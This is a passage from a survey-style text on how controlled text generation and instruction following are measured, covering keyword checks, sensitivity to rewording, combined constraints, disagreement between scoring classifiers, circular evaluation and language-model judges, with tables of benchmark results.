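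Later tests added conditions on where and how often words appear. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* includes instructions to use one keyword once and another twice, or to put a keyword at a particular word position in a particular sentence. *ConInstruct* (2025) includes constraints on the order of keywords and the distance between them. A program can check all of these by counting. ConInstruct also has instructions that specify which dictionary meaning a keyword should have. Checking these requires a judgement about meaning, because a word search can't distinguish a river bank from a savings bank.

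In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether more recent models used a keyword exactly once in a response. They paired each of 100 short factual or explanatory requests with a keyword that did not appear in the request, and collected three responses per model. The check ignored capitalization but matched whole words only, so "rivers" did not count as "river". The table gives the percentage of responses that passed when the instruction stated the requirement positively.

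| Model | Keyword used exactly once |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 91.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 73.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.3 |
| Mistral Small | 62.3 |

A seventh model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 23.3%. Zhan and colleagues left it out of their main comparisons because its saved responses in their word-count tests were so short that they could not rule out an error in collecting them. Across all seven models, the keyword was missing from 22.8% of responses and appeared more than once in 7.5%. Some of the responses counted as missing the keyword may have contained an inflected form of it.

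Most of these scores are well below ChatGPT's 97.3% from 2023, but they don't show that models have become worse at using keywords. Sun and colleagues let the model build a sentence around several related words and gave credit for each one it used. Zhan and colleagues required the model to answer a question and also use an extra word exactly once, and gave no credit if it inflected or repeated the word. They also ran the keyword test without the stronger models, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, that they later added to their word-count tests.

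An exact check doesn't remove sampling error. With 300 independent responses per model, the 3.7-point difference between GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have a margin of error of 4.8 points, so the table can't show which of the two is better.

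## Do scores hold when instructions are reworded or combined?

Sun and colleagues requested every topic with the same wording, "Write a sentence about", so their scores don't distinguish skill at the task from familiarity with the phrasing. A model trained on many requests of that form might do well on their test but poorly on "Give me a line or two on astronomy, would you?" A model that can write well about astronomy might also score badly because it handles this particular wording poorly.

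### Varying the wording

Chen, Xu and colleagues built the CoDI-Eval benchmark to cover many phrasings of each request. For each task they wrote 20 seed instructions by hand, with a placeholder for the sentiment or topic. They then gave GPT-3.5 a description of the task and a list of ten instructions with eight seeds filled in, and had it write the last two. They repeated this step to get 100 instructions per task.

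Next, GPT-3.5 rewrote instructions from this pool. Half the time the prompt named a basic style, such as formal, concise or polite. A fifth of the time it named a more unusual one, such as poetic or sarcastic, and the rest of the time it left the style open. The new versions went back into the pool, so GPT-3.5 could rewrite them again. For sentiment and topic, Chen and colleagues filled in the placeholder before GPT-3.5 rewrote the instruction, so the inserted word could change too, for example from "joy" to "joyful".

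Chen and colleagues kept 1,000 instructions for sentiment, balanced across nine classes, and 1,000 for topic, balanced across 18. Another 1,000 pair a sentiment with a topic. The wording ranges from "Write something of joy" to "The travel or adventure theme can be indicated by which sentence? Write it". In a manual check of 600 instructions from all the benchmark's tasks, 98.7% described the intended task correctly. However, the sample prompt opens with a fixed line telling the model that it is taking a test of controlled text generation, which may help it interpret an odd request.

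The classifiers are popular, and anyone can download them. The topic classifier gives each text a separate score between 0 and 1 for each topic, and the text passes if the requested topic scores above 0.5. A text about a football video game could therefore pass whether the requested topic was sports or gaming, whereas Sun and colleagues' classifier assigned each text only one topic.

Measuring sentiment requires two classifiers, one for positive, negative and neutral text and one for six basic emotions. Each text gets a label from both, so it counts as correct for two of the nine classes regardless of the request. Chance level is therefore about 22%, rather than the 11% for a single nine-class classifier.

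The table gives zero-shot success rates in per cent. The last column is the joint success rate on instructions that ask for both a sentiment and a topic. The first five rows come from Chen and colleagues. The last three rows cover 2024 models, which Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested with the same instructions and classifiers in *Towards Lightweight, Adaptive and Attribute-Aware Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation*.

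| Model | Sentiment | Topic | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.6 | 93.5 | 70.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 88.0 | 95.1 | 76.1 |
| LLaMA2-70B-chat | 82.5 | 90.6 | 64.7 |
| Alpaca-7B | 78.6 | 92.9 | 56.8 |
| LLaMA-7B | 53.9 | 60.9 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4o | 91.0 | 89.7 | 67.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 89.0 | 90.9 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 87.4 | 91.7 | 70.5 |

Alpaca scored 92.9% on topic in CoDI-Eval but only 58.9% with Sun and colleagues' single template. Varied wording is unlikely to have made the task easier. The gap probably arose because CoDI-Eval's topics, which include food, sports and music, are more distinct and its pass rule is more lenient. CoDI-Eval therefore measures how well models handle a wide range of phrasings, but not how much the phrasing affects scores. Measuring that effect would require separate scores for the seed instructions and their rewritten versions, which Chen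 and colleagues did not report.

### When examples stop helping

Few-shot examples helped every model in Sun and colleagues' test. In CoDI-Eval, five examples raised the sentiment score for only six of the 16 models tested with and without them, and the topic score for five. The joint score for sentiment and topic fell for all 16. GPT-3.5, for instance, gained 1.4 points on sentiment and 2.2 on topic but lost 4.9 on the two together.

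Chen and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the instructions, which means a randomly chosen example has little in common with the request that follows it. They tested this on 100 requests for an exact number of words. GPT-3.5 succeeded 8% of the time without examples. Random examples lowered that rate by 4 points, while examples of about the right length raised it by 7.

The contrast is sharpest for LLaMA-7B, which has had no instruction tuning. Adding examples to the prompt raised its topic score by 18 points in Sun and colleagues' test, where the examples used the same template as the request, but lowered it by 23 points in CoDI-Eval. Much of the gain in the first test may therefore have come from repeating the template.

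### The same request in several wordings

Measuring sensitivity to wording requires several versions of the same request. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) created nine variants of each IFEval prompt. Three rephrase the prompt, and three add an unscored requirement that doesn't conflict with the original ones. The last three change a detail, such as the required number of words, or put the same requirement in a different task.

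Their measure, reliable@k, counts a case as a success only if the model passes all k versions of the prompt. The table gives the percentage of cases passed for three of their 46 models. Each middle column combines the original prompt with three variants.

| Model | Original only | With rephrasings | With added requirements | With changed details | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 86.5 | 88.7 | 78.4 |
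| LLaMA-3.3-70B-Instruct | 92.1 | 88.9 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 71.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6 | 48.4 | 41.0 | 37.8 | 27.9 |

GPT-5 passed the original prompt but failed at least one of the three rephrasings in 5.5% of cases (95.9 − 90.4). On average, it may still pass rephrased prompts as often as the originals, because reliable@k gives no credit when a model fails the original and passes a rephrasing. A model that passed each prompt 95.9% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all ten in 66% of cases. GPT-5 passed all ten in 78.4% of cases, a higher share because its failures tend to fall on the same cases.

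Some variants are also harder than the original. In one of Dong and colleagues' examples, "at least 400 words" becomes "around 450 words", which rules out much longer answers. The drop to 78.4% therefore reflects both added difficulty and sensitivity to wording. The rephrasings are a better measure of sensitivity to wording alone.

Average scores can look much steadier. *PersistBench* (2026) tests whether models use stored information about a user where they shouldn't. In its 50-sample rewording experiment, paraphrasing changed the failure rate of Claude 4.5 Sonnet from 36% to 34% and that of Gemini 3 Pro from 68% to 76%, net changes of one and four samples. A stable average can still hide changed results on individual prompts, so reliable@k is more informative for someone who depends on a particular prompt.

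How a model was trained also affects how sensitive it is to rewording. *RAIN-Merging* (2026) compares accuracy on 200 IFEval prompts with accuracy on 600 paraphrases. A reasoning model did notably worse on the paraphrases, but after it was merged with an instruction-tuned model, it did slightly better on them than on the originals.

Dong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on further variants of the IFEval prompts, removing only exact matches with the test. The share of cases in which the model passed all ten versions rose steadily to more than 45%, whereas training on Alpaca's general instructions lowered it slightly. A high score on a well-known benchmark may therefore partly reflect training on prompts that resemble the benchmark's, even if none of them appears in it.

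Programs check IFEval's constraints, so classifier error does not affect these results. But the results do not show how much rewording affects how well the same models follow topic and sentiment constraints.

### Topic and sentiment together

If 80 of 100 texts have the right sentiment and 60 have the right topic, the average success rate is 70%. As with keywords, the separate rates only set limits on the joint rate, the share of texts that meet both constraints, which could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. If success on the two constraints is independent, the joint rate is the product of the separate rates, or 48%.

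Lorandi and Belz note that earlier papers usually reported the average. They computed both figures for texts that had to be positive or negative and cover one of four topics. Prior CTG and Multi CTG are specialised systems built on GPT-2. The product column is the sentiment rate multiplied by the topic rate. All figures are percentages.

| System | Sentiment | Topic | Average | Both | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
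| Prior CTG | 85.5 | 64.9 | 75.2 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| PPLM | 59.7 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 51.9 | 51.7 |
| LLaMa2 70B, zero-shot | 87.6 | 55.7 | 71.6 | 48.4 | 48.8 |
| Falcon 40B, zero-shot | 67.9 | 40.7 | 54.3 | 29.3 | 27.6 |
| Multi CTG | 50.1 | 24.9 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

Averaging the sentiment and topic scores can be misleading. Fewer than half of LLaMa2's texts met both constraints, though its average was 71.6%. With two sentiments and four topics, a system that ignored the request would score about 50% on sentiment and 25% on topic, and would meet both constraints one time in eight. Multi CTG's results are almost exactly at that level, yet its average is 37.5%.

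Each joint rate is within two percentage points of the product of the separate sentiment and topic rates, so success on sentiment was nearly independent of success on topic. The same calculation for GPT-4 in CoDI-Eval gives 0.916 × 0.935, or about 86%, far above the 70.2% that Chen and colleagues measured.

Dependence between sentiment and topic failures can't explain this gap. GPT-4 failed 8.4% of the sentiment instructions and 6.5% of the topic instructions. If those rates had held for the combined instructions, at most 14.9% of texts could have failed on sentiment, topic or both. But 29.8% failed, so GPT-4 must have done worse on at least one of the two when the instructions were combined.

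The combined instructions are a separate set with less evenly balanced classes. For example, disgust appears in 132 of them and fear in only 88. This imbalance is too small to explain the gap in scores. Even if every extra request came from a class that GPT-4 always fails and replaced one from a class it always passes, its score would drop by about 5 points on sentiment and 8 on topic.

Some of the pairs are probably harder to write well, such as disgust about education compared with joy about sports. A text that describes a feeling at length may also include too little about the topic for the classifier to score it above 0.5. Classifier error may explain some of the gap, since the automatic labels matched human ones less often on the combined task.

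In Lorandi and Belz's test, LLaMa2 did almost as well with the sentiment and topic constraints combined as with each separately. It scored 87.6% on sentiment and 55.7% on topic in the combined task, compared with 89.1% and 56.0% on separate tasks scored in the same way. Falcon's scores fell by about nine points on sentiment and six on topic. The effect of combining constraints therefore depends on the model. It probably also depends on the classes, because Lorandi and Belz had only eight pairs of broad classes, while CoDI-Eval has up to 162 narrower ones.

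GPT-3.5's lead of 5.9 points over GPT-4 on the combined instructions exceeds the margin of sampling error of about 4 points. The phrasing may have favored GPT-3.5, because an earlier version of it had rewritten the instructions. GPT-3.5 may also express emotions more bluntly than GPT-4, which would make them easier to classify.

Of the 2024 models, only Qwen2-72B scored higher than GPT-4 on the combined task, by 0.3 points. Fine-tuning helped much more. Zhu and colleagues trained models on about 71,000 examples that GPT-4 had generated for CoDI-Eval's six tasks, which raised Qwen2-72B's joint rate from 70.5% to 79.4%. Even the 7-billion-parameter version rose from 62.4% to 77.2%, seven points above GPT-4. The classifiers therefore allowed higher scores than the models achieved before fine-tuning, although the training may have taught the models a style that the classifiers recognise easily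 as well as how to combine two constraints.

### Longer lists of constraints

Small failure rates add up when instructions are combined. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, given one instruction at a time, included required keywords 98% of the time, used a keyword the right number of times in 96% of cases and avoided forbidden words in 95%. If these rates stayed the same when the instructions were combined, and the failures were independent, GPT-4o would meet all three constraints 89% of the time.

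In practice the single rates also fall as the list grows. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) fits the average success rate per constraint, across 15 models, with

success rate per constraint = 72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)

where k is the number of constraints. With eight constraints, the models met each one 40.7% of the time on average and all eight in 5.7% of cases. Independent failures would give less than 0.1%. As with LLaMa2's keywords, successes cluster, probably because some models are stronger and some sets of constraints are easier.

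Some constraints interfere with each other. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) tested all 231 pairs of 22 instructions and compared the rate of following both instructions with the product of the rates for each one alone. Fifteen pairs were logically impossible. About 12% of the others did significantly worse than the product, although the exact count depends on the significance rule. One model never wrote both exactly five bullet points and a section on assumptions, though a text can have both. Other pairs did better than the product, often when one instruction was to name sources, because a required section gave the model somewhere to put them.

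*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a 2025 study of keyword constraints alone, in which Jaroslawicz and colleagues gave 20 models between 10 and 500 keywords to include. The strongest models' scores stayed fairly steady up to a certain number of keywords and then declined more sharply.

A decline like this doesn't directly measure how many instructions a model can keep track of. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) points out that the constraints all apply to the same text, so adding more also makes the text harder to write. A person with the list in front of them would also struggle to fit 500 unrelated keywords into a readable report.

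### Failure to understand and failure to comply

A model may fail because it misread the instruction or because it couldn't do what was asked. Chen and colleagues say their scores reflect both causes and that it is hard to tell which one led to a particular failure. A request that combines a sentiment and a topic may be too complicated for a model to understand fully, whereas "exactly 50 words" is easy to understand but hard to carry out without an explicit way of counting.

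Their length results support the second half of this explanation. GPT-3.5 succeeded on 98% of requests for at least a given number of words but only 6% of requests for an exact number. The two requests are about equally easy to understand, though a long answer can satisfy the first by accident. They also fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on requests for texts of 10 or 200 words, which improved its results by 20% for 10 words but only 1% for 200. This training should have removed any confusion about what the requests meant, so the remaining failures on 200 words were probably failures to comply.

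Dong and colleagues use their prompt variants to draw a similar distinction. Rephrasing a prompt changes only what the model has to understand, while adding requirements or changing details also makes the response harder to plan and write. Most models did best on the rephrased prompts, which suggests that recent models fail IFEval's constraints more often because a compliant response is hard to write than because the instructions are hard to understand. The separation isn't perfect, since an added requirement also gives the model more to read.

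A model can also misunderstand an instruction and still pass. When asked to "write a text no longer than forty words, thank you!", Vicuna-7B replied "You're welcome!", which is within the limit. LLaMA2-13B-chat answered the question about the travel theme with a paragraph on Costa Rica, then asked the user to pick the sentence that best captured the theme. It apparently interpreted the request as a quiz, but a topic classifier would probably accept the paragraph as travel writing.

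Testing several wordings of a failed request would help to show why it failed. If the model fails only some versions, the phrasing is probably the obstacle. If it fails them all, it may be unable to follow the constraint, or, for topic and sentiment, the classifier may be rejecting texts that do comply.

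## How much does the score depend on the classifier chosen?

Papers on controlled generation usually score their systems with a single classifier, and they seldom use the same one. Lorandi and Belz give three examples that test for positive and negative sentiment. One paper used a RoBERTa classifier on continuations of book passages, another used a BERT classifier on the PPLM openings, and the third used a DistilBERT classifier on web text. Two of these classifiers were trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of labelled film reviews, and the other was trained on IMDB. As with PPLM and CoCon, the success rates can't be compared across papers.

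### Twelve systems, one procedure

Lorandi and Belz reran all the systems in the same way to make them comparable. They searched an archive of language-processing papers in September 2023 and found 110 that introduced a new model or method of control. Of these, 44 concerned sentiment, topic or keywords, but only ten came with public code and trained models. They dropped two whose topics didn't match the others, then added two methods that many papers use as baselines and two general models, Falcon 40B and LLaMa2 70B.

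Each system continued openings from four sources: 35 from the PPLM tests, 5,000 from web pages, 1,571 from short stories and 625 from captions. It wrote one text per opening for each requested class with each of three random seeds, or about 43,000 texts per system for sentiment. The averages weight each source by its size, so the web openings account for 69% of a score and the PPLM openings for 0.5%.

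Three existing classifiers were used for each constraint, without further training. The topic classifiers, built on the pretrained models DistilBERT, BERT and DeBERTa, were all trained on AG News, a set of news items in four classes (world, sports, business, and science and technology). Their accuracy on AG News ranged only from 93.8% to 94.8%. The sentiment classifiers varied more in accuracy. On Yelp reviews of businesses, T5 scored 95.2%, DistilBERT 90.5% and DeBERTa 85.7%, although DeBERTa was the only one trained on Yelp.

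The first table gives the sentiment success rate in per cent according to each classifier. The prompted models' scores are zero-shot.

| System | DistilBERT | T5 | DeBERTa | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 92.8 | 92.8 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| DisCup | 92.9 | 92.5 | 89.1 | 91.5 |
| GeDi | 95.0 | 97.6 | 81.0 | 91.2 |
| LLaMa2 70B | 90.6 | 92.3 | 89.3 | 90.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 79.8 | 79.7 | 79.9 | 79.8 |
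| PPLM | 74.8 | 73.3 | 73.3 | 73.8 |
| BOLT | 65.0 | 62.6 | 63.2 | 63.6 |
| CAT-PAW | 61.2 | 60.8 | 61.2 | 61.1 |
| DExperts | 50.5 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 50.4 |

The choice of classifier changes the score by less than four points for eight of the nine systems, but by 16.6 points for GeDi, enough to move it from first place to fourth. Sampling error can't explain GeDi's change, because the margin of error with 43,000 independent texts would be under half a point.

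GeDi steers GPT-2 with a smaller model that estimates how well each possible next word fits the requested class and its opposite. Its negative texts passed almost every time, but its positive texts passed less often. DeBERTa also tends to miss positive texts. It recognised only 73% of the positive Yelp reviews, though 98% of the reviews it labelled positive really were. Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *A Distributional Lens for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation*, also scored GeDi with a DeBERTa classifier trained on Yelp, probably the same one, and got 93.9% for negative texts and 70.7% for positive ones.

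DeBERTa passed 92.3% of Prior CTG's texts, a higher share than it got right on real reviews, so it is not too strict about positive text in general. Something about GeDi's positive texts makes DeBERTa reject them, and its accuracy on a benchmark does not reveal this.

### One topic or four

The topic classifiers are a better test of how much the choice of classifier matters, because they were almost equally accurate on AG News. Their scores on generated text still differ by up to 17 points.

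| System | DistilBERT | BERT | DeBERTa | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 87.0 | 85.6 | 80.2 | 84.3 |
| GeDi | 85.8 | 85.4 | 80.7 | 84.0 |
| PPLM | 68.6 | 65.9 | 81.9 | 72.1 |
| CAT-PAW | 58.3 | 55.2 | 72.6 | 62.0 |
| LLaMa2 70B | 59.2 | 59.9 | 47.6 | 55.6 |
| Falcon 40B | 50.3 | 48.5 | 38.8 | 45.9 |
| CTRL | 42.2 | 38.9 | 40.6 | 40.6 |

PPLM ranks third when DistilBERT or BERT is the classifier, but first when DeBERTa is. Switching to DeBERTa also raises the score of CAT-PAW, a related steering method, by at least 14 points, while LLaMa2 and Falcon lose about 10 or more.

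PPLM and CAT-PAW, the two systems that gain, each have a fixed list of topics, and Lorandi and Belz found matches in those lists only for science and technology. If DeBERTa assigns too many texts to that class, it will raise these two systems' scores and lower those of systems that also had to write about sports, business and world news.

The DeBERTa classifier could plausibly favor one topic because it consists of four separate yes-or-no classifiers, one per topic. Gu and colleagues appear to have used only the one for the requested topic and applied a threshold. Lorandi and Belz instead ran all four and took the topic with the highest probability. Probabilities from separately trained classifiers need not be on the same scale, so one of the four may give the highest probability too often when a text isn't clearly about any topic. News items usually have a clear topic, which would explain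 why the problem doesn't show up on AG News. The published scores fit this explanation but don't prove it.

The missing topics also make the averages hard to compare. Science and technology was the easiest of the four topics for every system, so PPLM's 72.1% comes from an easier test than LLaMa2's 55.6%. The 25% chance level also doesn't apply to PPLM's test. If every request is for the same topic, a system that ignores the request will pass as often as the classifier labels its output with that topic.

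### What averaging can and can't fix

Lorandi and Belz conclude that a single classifier is unreliable and use the average of three. They also tried a majority vote, in which a text passes if at least two classifiers accept it. Switching from the average to the vote raised GeDi's sentiment score from 91.2% to 97.4%, so that it swapped places with Prior CTG at the top of the ranking, and lowered PPLM's topic score from 72.1% to 65.3%. DeBERTa differed from the other two classifiers on both sentiment and topic, so they would mostly have outvoted it, and Lorandi and Belz kept the average for the single-constraint tests.

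We can't tell from either method which classifier is right about GeDi. The average understates GeDi's success rate by six points if T5 is right, and overstates it by ten if DeBERTa is right. Finding out would require human labels for a sample of GeDi's texts, which this study didn't have.

The three classifiers are also not fully independent, because some share training data. DistilBERT and T5 both learned sentiment from SST, and all three topic classifiers learned from AG News. Errors caused by a shared dataset can appear in every classifier trained on it, and averaging the scores or taking a vote won't remove them. Similar scores are therefore only weak evidence that the scores are right, but if the scores differ, that is good evidence that at least one is wrong.

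A simple precaution when comparing systems is to check whether a lead holds with every classifier. Prior CTG beats PPLM on sentiment by at least 18 points with every classifier, but it leads GeDi only with DeBERTa and in the average.

### Old scores and new ones

The original papers for six of the systems used one of the same sets of openings, which allows eight comparisons. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

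| System and constraint | Original paper | Re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG, sentiment | 99.7 | 91.6 |
| Prior CTG, topic | 97.8 | 89.7 |
| DExperts, sentiment | 95.4 | 50.5 |
| DisCup, sentiment | 94.3 | 92.2 |
| BOLT, sentiment | 80.1 | 64.9 |
| PPLM, sentiment | 78.8 | 82.2 |
| CAT-PAW, sentiment | 52.1 | 65.2 |
| CAT-PAW, topic | 49.1 | 76.5 |

Five of the eight scores fell. The correlation between old and new scores was 0.31, which is not statistically significant. Lorandi and Belz warn that published claims "may substantially misrepresent true system capabilities".

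Eight pairs are too few to conclude much from the correlation. The usual 95% interval around 0.31 runs from about −0.5 to 0.8, so the data are compatible with either no relationship or a strong one. The result also depends heavily on one system, DExperts. Without it, the correlation rises to 0.74, just below the usual significance threshold for seven pairs.

The comparison also changes more than the classifier, because the re-test generated new texts, sometimes with different settings. For example, CAT-PAW's topic score rose by 27 points, but the re-test covered only science and technology for that method. Only a test that scores the same texts with different classifiers, as in the two tables above, isolates the classifier's effect.

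### Two systems at chance level

DExperts fell by 45 points, far more than any other system. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, steer GPT-2 with two further models, an "expert" fine-tuned on positive film reviews and an "anti-expert" fine-tuned on negative ones. Before choosing each word, the method adjusts GPT-2's score for every candidate:

adjusted score = GPT-2's score + α × (expert's score − anti-expert's score)

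The number α sets the strength and direction of the steering. Liu, Sap and colleagues used 3.2 for positive text and −3.2 for negative text. If α is zero, the second term vanishes and GPT-2 generates the text without steering.

Lorandi and Belz's appendix lists α as 0.0. If they ran that value, they tested GPT-2 without any steering, and their re-test score of 50.5% on the web openings is to be expected. Liu, Sap and colleagues had chosen these openings because GPT-2 continues them positively about half the time, and in their own test it did so 50.02% of the time. Across all four sources, the three classifiers agreed to within 0.2 points.

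The listed setting and the scores suggest that DExperts ran without steering, but the listed setting could be a misprint. Rerunning the code with α at 3.2 would settle the question. If DExperts did run without steering, the choice of classifier doesn't explain the largest discrepancy in the comparison, and that discrepancy doesn't show that the original 95.4% was inflated.

Multi CTG, introduced by Gu and colleagues, may have had a similar problem. They reported 86.7% on sentiment and 84.8% on topic, but in the two-constraint re-test it scored 50.1% and 24.9%, which is chance level. A system that writes the same text for every request will get those scores no matter how many mistakes the classifiers make.

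Even weak steering should have raised the scores above those levels. Most likely, the requested classes never influenced the text, though matching texts to the wrong requests would have the same effect. The evidence is weaker than it is for DExperts because none of the listed settings points to the cause.

A chance-level score under every classifier is a warning sign in any re-test. Before drawing conclusions about the method, a researcher can run the system with the control method turned off and check whether the scores change.

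### Scoring with the classifier that steers

Some systems use a classifier while they write. If the same classifier then scores the result, the evaluation is circular.

*BOLT* (Liu, Khalifa and Wang, 2023) adds adjustable numbers to GPT-2's word scores and has it generate a text. A sentiment classifier rates the text, and the method changes the numbers in the direction that would improve the rating, with a smaller term to keep the text fluent. It repeats this up to eight times and keeps the best-rated version.

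A text can score higher by becoming more positive or by using more words that the classifier wrongly associates with positive reviews. Both raise the same score, so the steering process can't distinguish them. A success rate computed with the same classifier can't either, and will count the classifier's errors as successes.

Liu, Khalifa and Wang reported scores from the classifier used for steering, which they call internal, and from an external one. The table gives the percentage of texts with the intended sentiment for BOLT and three related methods.

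| System | Internal classifier | External classifier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix&Match | 96.1 | 85.0 | 11.1 |
| BOLT | 95.8 | 80.1 | 15.7 |
| MuCola | 93.2 | 86.6 | 6.7 |
| COLD | 61.5 | 55.1 | 6.4 |

All four methods score lower with the external classifier, and MuCola moves from third place to first. The external classifier may also be stricter in general, so the drops don't measure circularity exactly. But strictness alone would not easily explain why BOLT loses more than twice as many points as MuCola.

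The external classifier wasn't fully independent either. Like the internal one, it was a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on Yelp reviews, so the two may share some mistakes. This could help explain why BOLT scored a further 15 points lower in the re-test by Lorandi and Belz. Text length probably doesn't explain the drop. The re-test allowed up to 50 tokens, whereas the original test mixed texts of 12, 20 and 50 tokens, but the external classifier still passed 79.7% of BOLT's texts in a separate trial with 50 tokens.

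DeBERTa was also trained on Yelp data, yet it scored BOLT at 63.2%, slightly lower than DistilBERT did, so the shared Yelp data can't be the whole explanation. The remaining possible explanations are errors that RoBERTa models share and some difference in how the re-test ran the code.

Circularity can also be less direct. In *GeDi* (2020), the model that steers generation is trained partly as a classifier, with an objective that combines predicting text with telling the classes apart. Scoring the output with a separate classifier avoids using the same model to steer and score, but both models may have learned the classes from the same examples.

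### Training text and test text

Researchers often divide one dataset between the generator and the classifier. Gu and colleagues trained Multi CTG on a sample of AG News and the topic classifier on the rest. No text appears in both parts, so the classifier cannot rely on having memorised sentences from the generator's training data. But both parts share a style and criteria for what counts as business or world news. A generator that imitates AG News will therefore produce the kind of text the classifier labels most reliably, and will follow the same conventions in doubtful cases. For sentiment, Gu and colleagues trained the generator on IMDB and the classifier on Yelp, which is a harder and more informative test.

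The benefit of training a steering method and the scoring classifier on the same dataset is less clear. In the DExperts paper, the DExperts steering models and the classifier were both trained on SST, whereas GeDi was trained on IMDB, which looks like an advantage for DExperts. Liu, Sap and colleagues therefore retrained GeDi on SST, and its results became slightly worse. They also generated text with the positive or negative expert alone, without GPT-2, and found that it tended to turn every text towards films.

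The opposite problem arises when a classifier has to judge text unlike any it was trained on. All three topic classifiers in the re-test were trained on news, but nearly a third of the openings came from stories and captions. A story about a girl who saves up for a laptop isn't news, but the classifier still has to label it as world, sports, business, or science and technology. An accuracy of 94% on AG News is weak evidence of how often it will choose sensibly for text like this.

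The share of each class can also differ between the classifier's training data and the text it scores. Ashok and Póczos note that less than 15% of the comments in a widely used training set for toxicity classifiers are toxic. A classifier may learn that proportion and then be used to score a system that produces toxic text far more or far less often.

Ashok and Póczos suggest training the classifier on the kind of text it will score. The model under study continues up to 10,000 openings from the intended task, three times each. GPT-3.5 then labels every continuation using a short description of the constraint and a few examples, and a RoBERTa model is trained on those labels. This removes the mismatch in style between the training texts and the scored texts, and allows the study of constraints that have no dataset, such as "exciting", but the classifier also learns GPT-3.5's mistakes. Ashok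 and Póczos used these classifiers to steer and rerank text, and had people score such constraints to keep the evaluation from becoming circular.

### Are specialised systems better than prompting?

Lorandi and Belz conclude that specialised systems consistently outperform general models, while Ashok and Póczos found the reverse on most of their tasks. The two studies compared different things, so their results do not necessarily conflict.

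Ashok and Póczos compiled ConGenBench, which contains 17 task datasets and 18 datasets for training constraint classifiers, and ran their experiments on part of it. They mostly tested steering and prompting on the same 7-billion-parameter models, so model size favored neither method. For positive sentiment on Mistral 7B Instruct, human raters gave prompting 8.11 out of 10 and the better of two steering methods 7.53. Steering did better than prompting mainly on structural constraints, such as writing exactly two sentences.

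Ashok and Póczos did not test Prior CTG, GeDi or DisCup, the specialised systems that did best in the other study. DExperts is the only specialised method in both studies, and it probably ran without steering in one of them. Ashok and Póczos wanted to include BOLT, but its classifier has to share the language model's vocabulary table, and they couldn't fit two models of that size on their machines.

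Lorandi and Belz's conclusion understates how close their sentiment results are to those of Ashok and Póczos. Zero-shot LLaMa2 scored two points below the best specialised system and well above PPLM, BOLT, CAT-PAW and DExperts. It ranked second when DeBERTa was the classifier.

The large gap is on topic, where GeDi and Prior CTG lead LLaMa2 by more than 28 points. These two systems use the four AG News classes as their categories. LLaMa2 only received an instruction to continue an opening "with a World topic" or similar. In AG News, "world" means international affairs, such as wars and elections, but the prompt didn't include this definition. World and business were the hardest topics for every system except GeDi and Prior CTG, as one would expect if the others had no information about the labelling scheme. Ashok and Póczos asked for text "about World events", which is clearer, and their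 raters judged, without reference to AG News, whether it was world news.

The few-shot examples also put the prompted models at a disadvantage. For the PPLM and web openings, the prompt presented a sentence about the cooling of the moon's interior as positive and one about the size of a test sail as negative, though both are neutral. The sail sentence was also the example of a business text. LLaMa2's sentiment score fell from 90.7% to 82.1% with few-shot prompts, and Falcon's fell from 79.8% to 65.8%. Ashok and Póczos wrote examples that had the requested sentiment, and the smaller version of Falcon scored slightly higher with them than without them.

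The study is also limited because it tested only requests for positive sentiment and for one topic out of many, with 50 openings for sentiment and 20 for topic. A fair comparison would give both kinds of system the same definition of each class, request every class equally often, and have people label a sample of the texts.

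## What changes when a language model does the judging?

A topic classifier trained on AG News has no class for gardening. To test whether a model can write about gardening, a researcher would have to find labelled texts and train another classifier. The researcher could instead give a large language model the constraint and the text, and use it to judge whether the text meets the constraint.

This kind of LLM judge needs no training set. It can handle a constraint as specific as "a hopeful paragraph about Saturn's rings", and it can grade a text on a scale instead of only choosing a class. But the score depends on the judge's prompt and settings as well as the underlying model.

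### Filling in the blank

An early version of this idea used a language model that couldn't follow instructions. Ke, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *CTRLEval*, scored texts with PEGASUS, a 568-million-parameter model trained to fill gaps in text. To check for positive sentiment, they added a sentence with a gap, such as "It was ___", and compared the probabilities of two words:

score = P(good) ÷ (P(good) + P(bad))

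If PEGASUS gives "good" a probability of 6% and "bad" 2%, the text scores 0.75. A single phrasing could bias the result, so Ke and colleagues averaged the score over many combinations of phrasing and label words, using 72 for sentiment and 32 for topic. They gave more weight to combinations whose label words had a higher total probability.

They tested the method on 360 sentiment texts and 960 topic texts from four steering systems, including PPLM and CoCon. Five people rated each text from 1 to 5 on how well it matched the requested attribute. The table gives the Pearson correlation with the average rating, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none.

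| Scoring method | Sentiment | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| CTRLEval | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Trained classifier | 0.22 | 0.36 |

The trained classifiers were right on 94% of IMDB test reviews and 92% of HuffPost test articles, yet their scores for generated text were only weakly correlated with people's ratings. CTRLEval, which used no labelled examples, matched people's ratings clearly better on topic. Its advantage on sentiment is doubtful, because the rank correlation was almost the same for both methods (0.30 and 0.29).

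### Checking a classifier with a general model

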